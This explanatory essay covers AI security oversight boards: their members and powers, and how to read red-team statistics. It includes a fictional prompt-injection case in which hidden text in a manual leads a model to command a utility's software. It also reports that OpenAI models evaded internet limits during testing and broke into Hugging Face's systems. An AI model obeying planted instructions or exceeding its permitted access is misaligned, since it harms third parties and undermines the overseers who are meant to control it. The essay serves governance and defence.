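# Oversight boards for AI security: who sits on them, what they can enforce, and how they balance openness with secrecy

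## What an oversight board reviews, and who sits on it

An oversight board for AI security is a standing group, separate from the people who build an AI system, that reviews the system's safety and security and either advises its owner or makes decisions that bind the owner. It may be a committee of the company's directors, a panel of outside experts, or a group of employees who meet alongside their main jobs. Microsoft's AETHER Committee advises the company's leadership on AI, while Meta's Oversight Board can overrule Meta on what stays up on Facebook and Instagram. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) uses the term "ethics board" for all of these, defining it as any collective body that exists to make an organisation behave more ethically.

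Security boards have a narrower job. They review the results of attempts to break a system, the defences the company built in response, and the remaining risk. Few developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) have one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared twelve developers and credited only OpenAI, the Korean company Naver and Anthropic with board-level oversight of risk. Anthropic scored much lower than the other two; its directors received safety reports but had no dedicated risk committee. More should follow, since six US companies have told the White House that they aim to convene an independent board committee by 31 January 2027 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

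### One release, from first attack to board meeting

Suppose a company plans to sell a new model that can read documents and operate software, and its first customers include a hospital group and an electricity utility. The company and its numbers are fictional, but the steps follow the usual order.

It starts with red teaming, which means authorised attempts to make a system fail or do harm so that its owner finds the weaknesses first. *Artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, adds that the effort is structured and that testers often work with the developers. Here eight testers log 900 attempts in three weeks. Of these, 40 succeed, and the testers sort them into four weaknesses. In the worst one, which security researchers call prompt injection, a tester hides an instruction in white text inside a supplier's maintenance manual. When a member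 of the utility's staff asks the model to summarise the manual, the model follows the hidden instruction and sends a command to the utility's scheduling software.

The board will eventually read about the four weaknesses but not the 860 failed attempts, which would show how hard the testers tried and in which directions. It also can't see what nobody attempted. Three weeks is short compared with the six months of evaluation that GPT-4 had before its release. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny for the frontier models of that time. The testers also worked only on the version that customers will use and did not examine how the company's own staff and software agents use the model. That is a serious gap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes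 how OpenAI models got round limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

Next the engineers add safeguards, which are defences against misuse, theft or unintended action by an AI system. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey from a governance research centre, sorts current practice into five kinds: filtering the training data, further training to shape the model's behaviour, monitoring, control over who gets access, and evaluation before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds the sandbox, an isolated environment that contains a model during research. In the invented case, the engineers retrain the model to ignore instructions inside documents, put a filter in front of it, and limit the software-control features to vetted customers. They also consider making a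 human confirm every command, but product managers object that this would slow the utility's work, and the company drops the idea. The board's papers will describe the safeguards the company chose but won't mention human confirmation, although a director might well have thought it worth the delay.

The red team then returns for a five-day retest and replays the 40 attacks that had worked. This time 38 fail, and the two that still work both use hidden text. On the last afternoon, one tester invents a new variant, gets it through on the second try, and writes in the log that there is no time to pursue it.

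The company's 95% figure is the true share of old attacks that no longer work, but it doesn't measure what share of a determined outsider's attacks would fail. Anderljung and colleagues warn that fixed tests invite gaming and cite Volkswagen, which designed cars to meet emissions standards only while regulators were testing them. Test results can also overstate security without any cheating, because engineers who know which 40 attacks are coming will fix those 40. In its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI allows for a related uncertainty by committing to treat what testers can get a frontier model to do in one round as a lower bound on what it can do.

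Management now summarizes some 200 pages of logs in six. Three days before their meeting, the directors read that the safeguards stop 95% of known attacks, that the residual risk (what remains with the safeguards in place) is low, and that management recommends release on the planned date. The summary leaves out the tester's note about the last afternoon. Nobody lied to the board, but each person cut what seemed least useful to the next reader, who always had a release date to meet.

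According to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments, its internal Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff from several departments, assesses risk levels and safeguards and makes recommendations to leadership. Under its governance framework, OpenAI also records why it considers the risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. A board should want the list of conditions most, since directors can use it to decide what to watch for after they vote. At board level, OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI reported that the SSC had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model and would continue to receive regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release.

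The stakes can be much higher than in the invented case. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said a model at that level requires stronger safeguards. The argument for releasing such a capable model depends mostly on those safeguards, which are the hardest part for a director to judge from six pages.

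### What the board leaves to others

An oversight board judges whether the company should accept the residual risk on a given date, for given customers, and on evidence that will always be incomplete. Other people do the work before and after that judgment, including the red team's testing, which the board would do badly if it tried to repeat it.

Engineers find the causes of problems and build fixes, but they are poorly placed to judge whether their own fixes are sufficient. Internal audit checks whether the company followed its own procedures, including whether the retest took place and the right person signed it off, and whether risk management works in practice. Schuett and colleagues think an ethics board doing the same checks would add little at a company with a working internal audit function, but a good deal at a company without one. Even in the second case, they doubt that most board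 members would have the expertise or the time.

External evaluators are outside organisations that test a model or a company's safeguards and report on them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, named four that had begun working inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Evaluators supply evidence that management did not write, so they are the obvious remedy for the filtering in the invented case, provided the board receives their findings in full. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues want serious or unresolved concerns to go to the directors or a comparable body. If the evaluators report that two attacks get through, someone else still has to decide whether that is too many.

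Regulators set duties for a whole industry and check that companies meet them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that California's frontier AI law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the power to verify the claims. A regulator can compare developers and has legal authority, but it will rarely be present, as a board can be, in the week when a company settles a release date.

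Having an oversight board does not guarantee proper scrutiny. Anderljung and colleagues cite Enron's collapse as a warning. The energy company's external auditors missed a continuing fraud, partly because they depended on management and partly because the committee that oversaw them, in effect the oversight board, lacked expertise and resources.

### What each kind of member can judge

Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise. A board that reviews systems for hospitals or power grids also needs people who run hospitals or grids. Members with different expertise will question different parts of the six-page summary.

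The technologist sees "95% of known attacks" and asks how the retest was done: who the testers were, whether they knew how the new filter worked, and whether anyone tried to beat it or only replayed the old list. Those questions lead to the log and the note about the last afternoon. A technologist can tell the board that the test was too easy, but the consequences are a separate question, since an attack can be technically trivial and do no damage, or be very hard and cut off a hospital. Somebody who understands neural networks may also know nothing about pathogens, and Anderljung and colleagues doubt that any single person or team could have all the expertise needed to scrutinize these models.

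A lawyer reads the same summary to determine what the company promised the utility, whether the surviving attacks oblige the company to notify anybody, and who is liable if a false command cuts the power. The lawyer also knows how contracts and trade secrets limit what the board may disclose. Legal thresholds can be quite precise. For example, the systemic risks in OpenAI's framework include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of losses, in a single incident. A lawyer can say whether a scenario meets such a threshold, but needs someone else to estimate the damage. An accident that killed ten patients might fall below that threshold, but no sensible board would dismiss it for that reason.

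An ethicist is useful here because they ask who bears the harm. The company profits from the release and the utility saves staff time, but a patient on a home ventilator at the end of the utility's line gains almost nothing and never agreed to the risk. Schuett and colleagues note that AI companies are often remote from the people their systems affect most, and they argue that a more varied board is more likely to spot unprecedented risks. However, the ethicist needs someone else to estimate how likely the harm is, because without that estimate, concern for the patient could justify blocking every release or none.

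The fourth reader works in the utility's control room. She knows whether staff can reverse the command, how long the night shift would take to notice it, and whether the manual fallback still works. The equivalent might be a pharmacist at a hospital, who knows which dosing errors a nurse would catch, or a fraud officer at a bank, who knows which payments nobody can recall. Members like these can explain to a board what "low residual risk" means in practice. They can't say how likely an attack is, and what is true of one control room may not be true of another. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported on the company's plan for a Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders.

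Most boards are large enough to include all four. Those that Schuett and colleagues surveyed mostly had between 10 and 20 members, though Google's short-lived advisory council had 8 and Meta's board had 22. Members' time is more limited. None of the external boards appeared to require full-time work, and the ethics board at Axon, which makes equipment for police forces, held two official meetings a year, with ad hoc contact in between. Someone who comes in twice a year is unlikely to read a 200-page log, however well qualified they are. Axon paid members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended, while press reports put the pay at Meta's board in six figures.

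### Insiders, outsiders and security clearance

Employees know where the log is, which manager writes optimistic summaries, and whom to ask about the safeguard that was dropped in a meeting. But their salaries, and often their shares, depend on the release. Schuett and colleagues also point out that senior management can disband an internal board, and that its members have less protection if they push for unwelcome measures.

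Outsiders can be blunter than insiders, but they take longer to learn how the company works and need briefings until they do. Even directors have this problem, since many serve part-time and rely on the information management gives them. Independence also depends partly on who controls funding and access. Anderljung and colleagues, writing about outside scrutiny generally, note that a developer who picks and pays the scrutineers can pressure them, and that whoever controls access has something close to a veto. The same applies to a board whose members owe their seats to the chief executive. An information right, meaning a right to reports, data or access that doesn't depend on management's goodwill, helps outsiders more than insiders, who could often have asked a colleague.

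Some risks further limit who can usefully sit on a board. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and Anderljung and colleagues suspect that only a few government actors have the expertise to assess some biological risks. A board that wants to judge such risks itself needs members with security clearance. Many of those will be current or former officials with similar careers, so the board loses some of the variety it was looking for. If only some members have clearance, one of them may be unable to tell the others why she is worried, and they must then rely on her word when they vote.

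### Three aims that pull apart

In the invented case, the technologist asks for the full log, and the employee on the board remembers the rejected safeguard. The board lets the hospital version go ahead, holds back software control for the utility until a human confirms every command, and orders two more weeks of testing with hidden text. The chair signs the decision. The right to delay or stop a release is called a halt power, and many boards lack it.

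The company must then decide what to publish. It wants transparency, so that outsiders can check the claims; security, so that attackers learn nothing useful; and accountability, so that someone answers for the decision.

If the company publishes the two surviving attacks word for word, independent researchers can repeat the retest and may well find the variant that the tester had no time for, but so can anyone who wants to send commands to a power company. The usual solution is to redact the report, which means removing parts of it before publication for security, commercial or legal reasons. But readers of the redacted version can't tell whether the attacks were trivial or alarming, or whether a passage was cut because it would help an attacker or because it would embarrass a manager. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer only a narrow right to redact reports by evaluators who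 work inside the company. The evaluator would keep editorial control and would tell readers whether any cut is material to the conclusions.

Redaction reduces transparency more than it reduces accountability. The company can publish the chair's name, the date, the number of attacks that still worked and the condition the board imposed, and send the exact wording to the utility and a regulator. If something goes wrong in March, people know which chair to question, and the regulator can use the unredacted record to question her. Even this version carries a risk, because an attacker can learn where to start from the words "hidden text in documents". If the company removes those words too, no outsider can judge whether requiring confirmation of each command was the right condition.

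## The powers boards are given in charters, contracts and laws

The chair in the invented case could hold back the utility's version because some document gave her that right. If her board had been purely advisory, she could have signed the same decision and the product managers could have shipped anyway. Charters, contracts and laws set out a board's powers, but they are poor evidence of how it uses them, since a board with strong powers on paper can still meet twice a year and approve everything.

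### Five questions for whoever writes the charter

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of a board into five questions: what its responsibilities are, what legal structure it has, who sits on it, how it reaches decisions and whether they bind the company, and what resources it gets. Membership attracts most of the publicity, as when Google shut its advisory council a week after announcing it, following a row over its members. But a company can choose excellent members and still leave them with nothing to do, depending on how it answers the other four questions.

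Schuett and colleagues list six jobs a board might take on. It could advise the directors, oversee releases and publications, help assess particular risks, review how the company manages risk in general, interpret the company's ethical principles, or hear from whistleblowers. For security, overseeing releases probably matters most, because the company can still fix a weakness or withhold the model before release. A board can influence release decisions through general policy. It might favour structured access, where customers use the model through an interface the company controls and nobody can download it, or a staged release, where the company releases a smaller version first and watches for misuse. It can also judge releases one at a time, and commission its own red team or audit if it doubts management's. Schuett and colleagues warn that if a board helps assess risks, other teams may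 work less thoroughly because they expect it to catch what they miss.

A board can also give whistleblowers a confidential place to report problems. If an engineer finds a severe flaw and the research lead threatens to fire anyone who talks about it, going to a newspaper might expose the flaw to attackers. A board inside the company, or under contract to it, can hear the details without spreading them and take the matter to the directors. The tester who ran out of time on the last afternoon could have used such a contact. Schuett and colleagues think the role is very promising, but they add that a clumsy board could easily make things worse, and that employees must know about the channel and trust it.

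Legal structure determines who can abolish the board. An internal board exists for as long as management wants it. An external board can be a separate nonprofit or company, tied to the developer by a contract that a court can interpret. Its funding can also be placed beyond the company's reach. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board at the start, so a bad quarter would not cut off the board's money.

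Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that an ethics board usually can't force the directors to do anything. Its influence then depends on direct contact with them, ideally with a committee that deals with risk, and on their willingness to act. If the directors care mainly about profit or prestige, good advice will have little effect.

### Who can act when a company ignores its board

The weakest arrangement is private advice, such as Microsoft's AETHER Committee gives. If a company's leaders ignore the advice, the committee's members can argue, go to the directors or resign, but people outside the company are unlikely to know that any advice was given.

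When a board publishes its reports, outsiders can use them to put pressure on the company. Axon's ethics board published reports on face recognition and licence-plate readers, which journalists, civil rights groups and police departments could quote when challenging the company. They could embarrass Axon or buy from another supplier, but Axon did not have to answer them.

Under a comply-or-explain rule, a company must carry out a recommendation or give reasons, usually in public, for not doing so. The UK Corporate Governance Code has long worked this way for companies listed in London, and Meta has a similar duty to respond to its Oversight Board's recommendations. Shareholders of the London-listed companies decide whether a reason is good enough and can vote against directors who give a bad one. A regulator can pursue a company that gives no explanation, but has much weaker grounds for acting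 against one that gives a poor explanation.

The power to halt a release is stronger, though how strong depends largely on where the company writes it down. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe enough to release, lets the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) demand reports from management and lets the board reverse a decision. The board has real power over a release, because it could fire an executive who released a model against its decision. However, a company can remove a power that it grants in its own policy, and no outsider would have grounds to stop the change.

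An agreement with a public authority solves this, because the company can't rewrite it alone. Facebook accepted one in 2019, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, fined it $5 billion for breaking earlier privacy commitments. The settlement required the company to set up an independent privacy committee of its board. An independent nominating committee chooses the members, and only a supermajority of the board can remove them. An outside assessor reports to the committee every quarter, and Mark Zuckerberg had to certify compliance personally, with civil and criminal penalties for a false certificate. If the company breaks any of these terms, the FTC can go to court.

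Laws are the strongest basis for a board's powers, at least in principle. A legislature can set fines for companies that ignore their duties, and it can give a board authority that no company granted. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the power to approve or reject key decisions in a single national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The board would focus especially on decisions to train new models or expand a system's permissions. Staff would have protected channels for dissent, and both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. No US law gives a board that kind of authority over a private AI developer.

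This order ranks recommendations by how hard they are to ignore, which is only loosely related to how much good they do. A company with billions in revenue may change nothing after a $1 million fine, but a trusted adviser may privately persuade it to change a design in an afternoon.

### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

The SSC has the strongest documented powers of any board at a frontier developer because OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed those of California and Delaware to allow the change. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that the two attorneys general secured. The terms are in a memorandum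 of understanding with California and a statement of no objection from Delaware.

The concession the group considers most important is that the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, when they decide safety and security issues. They may not weigh stockholders' financial interests. On paper, an OpenAI director who let revenue influence a decision about whether to delay a release over safety concerns would be in breach, while a director at most companies would have to think about how to justify the delay to investors.

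As a committee of the nonprofit's board, the SSC has a duty only to the mission. It oversees and reviews safety and security in both the development and the deployment of models. Oversight of development matters because the models that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal testing, before there was any release to halt. The committee also has a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security. It can require mitigations, including halting a release, and Delaware's statement allows it to do so even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair has testified that it formally requested a delay twice.

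That chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the corporation's. Under California's memorandum he may attend the corporation's board meetings and see the information its directors receive about AI safety. This right is useful because he doesn't have to know what to ask for. The agreements also required that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director sit only on the nonprofit's board. As of September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not named one. Apart from Kolter, then, the two boards had the same members. The corporation must give the nonprofit the resources and personnel it reasonably needs for its mission, but this requirement sets no minimum staff or funding for the SSC.

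These powers depend heavily on what counts as a "safety and security" issue. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of the term or the contract language behind the approval right. In the invented case, the company decided to drop human confirmation of every command. If OpenAI's directors were reviewing that as a safety decision, they would have to disregard revenue, and the SSC could overrule them. Treated as a product design decision, it would also involve shareholders' interests, and the committee might never hear of it. Someone at the company has to classify each decision, usually before any director sees it.

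If OpenAI released a model that the SSC had halted, the attorneys general could enforce the agreements. Members of the public generally could not, because charity law leaves most enforcement to the state. But the attorneys general would first need to know about the breach. They would probably learn of open defiance, but if the committee approved a release after receiving a misleading summary, there would be no obvious breach for anyone to report. The agreements require the corporation to publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, and Not For Private Gain wants it to disclose when the SSC used its powers, what staff the committee has and how it learned of incidents. The group also asks whether the committee's contractual rights would survive a stock market listing. OpenAI could settle several of these points by publishing the documents.

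### Anthropic's trust chooses the directors

Anthropic's main check, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, is one step further from the release decision because it acts by electing a majority of the company's directors. Its trustees may not directly hold company stock. Both rules come from the company's filing to go public, as reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). The trustees choose their own successors.

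The trust does not review red-team results or approve releases. A trustee who thought a model dangerous would have to persuade the directors, or replace some of them and hope the new ones acted, and by then customers might have been using the model for months. The power to choose directors is therefore badly suited to stopping an imminent release, but over several years it could matter more than a veto, because the directors appoint the chief executive and set the company's priorities.

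Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to a model's capabilities, management agreed to share a decision to go ahead with a model, and the reports behind it, with the directors and the trust before acting on it. This gives trustees time to object, but no right to block the decision.

The filing also shows limits on the trust's influence. A single share, held through a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's seats. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. Anthropic had no dedicated risk committee when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared developers in 2025. To meet its latest promise to the White House, it would need to create a new body or give an existing committee a new job.

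### The White House Accord

That promise dates from 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

The companies agreed to four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that the models don't hack into systems. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems the team finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess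 the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external reviewers, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

This would be a clear improvement for the directors with the six-page summary. They would hear from the auditor directly, so management could no longer choose which of the auditor's doubts to pass on. But the accord's four layers do not include a right to stop a release. Directors with a duty to ensure that problems get fixed could reasonably conclude either that a model should wait for the fix or that it can be released and fixed next quarter.

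The companies have since accepted dates. Stan lists three commitments for 31 December 2026: an internal safety team, an external auditor, and a roadmap for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027. By the same day, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet and review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a committee could hold its first meeting on time with no audit to review and with standards that took effect the same day.

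OpenAI already had the SSC when it signed, but it has to decide whether a committee of the nonprofit's board is enough or whether the corporation needs another. None of the other five signatories appears to have announced a new committee for the purpose by early December 2026. Meta could use the privacy committee that the FTC imposed on it as a model.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding". A federal AI task force started work in October and later agreed the accord's dates with the signatories. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility, but the accord gives it no power to fine them.

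#### The case for a voluntary accord

The accord's defenders think the companies have enough reason to behave. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote Trump telling reporters, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake." He also expected the companies to police one another. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the accord set out expectations and that the industry's leaders would provide the necessary oversight and transparency. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

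Londono (2026) gives a more qualified defence of the framework in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He thinks the framework could lead to a standard for self-regulation and calls it a positive step in many ways, but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Speed is a good argument for this side. The companies had dates for auditors and board meetings within ten weeks of signing, and Congress rarely moves that fast. The accord also states that it may make sense over time to turn the steps into laws and regulations, according to the text quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Companies that have run board committees for a year would know more about what such a law should require.

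The claim about rivals policing one another is weaker. They have a motive to expose one another's failures, but they can't see into one another's test environments. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack on Hugging Face, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. A competitor without access to OpenAI's systems would probably not have noticed sooner.

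#### The case against

Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The scope determines what the board committee sees. For example, a company could tell its auditor to examine only the models it sells and leave out the ones its own engineers use. The auditor might then truthfully report that every control it examined was working, and the committee would see no problem to fix.

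Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a signatory, said that day that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion", Rugaber and colleagues reported. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole effort. That is a small group to monitor six companies unless it has staff and a right to information.

The critics are right about enforcement, though a voluntary promise can indirectly acquire legal force. The FTC's case against Facebook began with privacy promises that the agency said the company had not kept. The case led to a binding order in 2012, and breaches of that order led to the board committee of 2019, a process that took most of a decade. A company that falsely told the public it had an independent AI safety committee might face a similar claim of deception. But a company that had only said it aimed to hold a meeting, and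 then didn't hold it, would have a fairly easy defence.

### What legislators require inside the company

European rules come closest to prescribing an oversight body. The AI Act puts duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives them a way to show compliance. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a signatory assigns oversight of systemic risk to its board or another suitable independent body, such as a board risk or audit committee or an independent council. Smaller companies can give the job mainly to one director. Those responsible must have adequate staff, money, computing power and access to information.

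This addresses the question about resources better than most company charters do, but it doesn't give the committee a halt power. Not every provider has to follow the code. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, and a provider that doesn't sign can demonstrate compliance with the Act in other ways. The European Commission enforces the Act, with fines for these providers of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. What happens to a company that ignores its own risk committee therefore depends on whether it also broke the Act.

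California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, is less specific about who should provide oversight. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, their internal governance practices for ensuring they follow their own risk procedures. A board committee would qualify, and a responsible executive might too. The law does give directors one useful right to information. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel for staff who work on the most serious risks, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The rule doesn't require them to share a report with a director accused in it.

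A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If it promises in the framework that a committee will approve certain releases, skipping the committee can become a violation, for which the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million. A company can therefore turn its board's internal power to halt releases into a legal duty by writing it into the framework.

A company may prefer to put fewer commitments in writing. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to comply with California's law and the EU code, is a weaker version of its Preparedness Framework. The newer document drops the internal Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging whether safeguards are sufficient. Work with third parties on evaluations and stress tests is now only something OpenAI "may" seek. The newer framework also largely leaves out models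 used only inside the company, which the older one covers. The group dislikes OpenAI's restructuring, which affects how it reads the company's documents, and OpenAI has kept the Preparedness Framework in effect. Still, the comparison fits the incentive, since lawyers tend to remove promises from a document once the company can be fined for breaking them.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to name senior personnel responsible for compliance. Later amendments brought the act closer to SB 53, with its published frameworks and internal governance practices. The act sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. That office will be able to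 look at what a company's board does, but the law does not require the company to have a board committee for AI.

#### What Amodei's plan would add

Amodei wants federal law to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He would also have companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

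These measures would mainly strengthen people outside the boardroom, but directors would benefit too. They would have evidence from sources other than management, and a waiting period long enough to read it. A board that wanted to stop a training run could also point to a regulator with the power to do the same. But directors might relax once the government held a veto, much as Schuett and colleagues fear that testers will relax once a board joins in. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, raised a different objection, calling the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

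### Who checks the auditors

Board committees under the accord will rely heavily on auditors, but it is not clear what an AI auditor has to know or do. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but her question is fair, because two auditors can both report that they have assessed the same filter when one replayed 40 old attacks and the other spent six weeks inventing new ones.

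The same gap appears in proposals for legislation. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework includes third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the blueprint's obligations form a sequence rather than a list, and that audits, severe-risk evaluations and comparable transparency reports all depend on prerequisites the blueprint doesn't state. An agreed way to measure the risk seems to be one of them. Without it, a committee can learn that its company passed an audit but not how that audit compares with a rival's.

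Financial auditing offers a precedent. After Enron, whose auditors and oversight committee both failed, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets standards for their work, inspects them and can discipline them. The act also made a committee of independent directors at each listed company responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the company's auditor. The committee can hire its own advisers at the company's expense.

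An AI version could set minimum standards for red teaming and for access to models and logs, then inspect a sample of audits to see whether the auditors had met them. Attack methods can change within months and companies soon learn to train for a fixed test, which are problems accountants mostly don't face. The standards would therefore probably have to specify effort, independence and access more than particular attacks. The accord has the companies meet regularly to establish standards and best practices themselves, which may produce sensible standards but lets companies write the ones they are audited against. The other half of the precedent needs no new agency, since any of the six signatories could let its board committee choose the external auditor, set the fee and decide when to replace the auditor.

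### The powers side by side

The table compares the bodies whose founding terms are clearest. "None stated" means the terms described above include no right to stop a release, although directors may have other ways to stop one.

| Body | Who appoints | Members | Information rights | Halt power | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | The nonprofit's board | Part-time nonprofit directors; the chair does not sit on the corporation's board | The chair may attend the corporation's board meetings and see its directors' AI safety information | Yes, and it can require other mitigations | Attorneys general of California and Delaware |
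| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | Trustees who may not directly hold company stock | Advance notice of decisions to go ahead with models, under the 2024 policy | No; it elects a majority of directors | Courts, under the company's corporate charter |
| Board committee under the White House Accord | Each company's board | Independent directors | Reports from control teams, internal auditors and external auditors | None stated; it ensures that the company fixes problems | Nobody |
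| Facebook's privacy committee under the 2019 settlement | The board, through an independent nominating committee | Independent directors | Quarterly reports from an outside assessor | None stated | FTC, through the courts |
| Oversight body under the EU code | The company | A board committee or independent council; mainly one director at smaller companies | Access to the information needed for oversight | None stated | European Commission, for breaches of the AI Act |

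## What experiments and testers' accounts tell a board about defences

Directors who can stop a release depend mostly on red-team results to decide when to do so. They usually receive these results as a percentage, or as a sentence such as "none of the attacks succeeded". How much that sentence should reassure them depends partly on arithmetic, which is the easier part, and partly on how closely the testers resembled the people who will attack the system later.

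### What 300 failed attacks can prove

If testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and every one fails, the safeguard may still let through one attack in a hundred. At that rate, the chance of 300 failures in a row is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. At a rate of one in fifty, the chance falls to about 0.2%. Statisticians would put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 1%, because if the true rate were any higher, at least 95% of such 300-attempt tests would have turned up a success.

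For other numbers of attempts, if all n fail, the bound on the success rate is roughly 3/n, so 300 failures give a bound of 1% and 3,000 give 0.1%. The bound is the success rate p at which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, p is roughly 3/n.

A bound of 1% still allows many successes when a system has a lot of users. If people make a million similar attempts, the 300 failures are consistent with anywhere from zero to 10,000 successes. To lower the bound to one in a million, the testers would need about three million attempts without a success. Even one person who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of getting through at least once if the true rate is 1%.

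The same reasoning applies to the hypothetical company whose retest stopped 38 of 40 old attacks. Two of the 40 attacks succeeded, a rate of 5%, but with so few attempts the upper bound on the true rate is about 15%. Even that figure is generous to the company, because its engineers had fixed the system against those same 40 attacks.

Directors should also ask whether the attempts were independent. Suppose the testers made the 300 attempts by wording each of six ideas in 50 ways, and that wordings of the same idea nearly always succeed or fail together. They have then effectively made six attempts, and the upper bound on the success rate is 39%. Management could truthfully report "300 attacks, no successes" whether or not the attempts were independent.

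### What happens when attackers adapt

More test attempts would tighten the bound, but only for attackers who behave like the testers. Someone determined to break into a power company's scheduling software will study what failed and change the attack. Security researchers call such a person an adaptive attacker, and a success rate measured on old attacks puts no upper bound on how often one will succeed.

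Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested how well 12 published defences hold up when attackers adapt to them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The defences were of four broad types: added instructions to the model, extra training on known attacks, separate filters, and hidden checks whose contents the attacker isn't supposed to know. The inventors of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks got through. The researchers tuned automated attacks to each defence, used plenty of computing power, and checked the successes by hand. Against most of the 12, more than 90% of the attacks worked.

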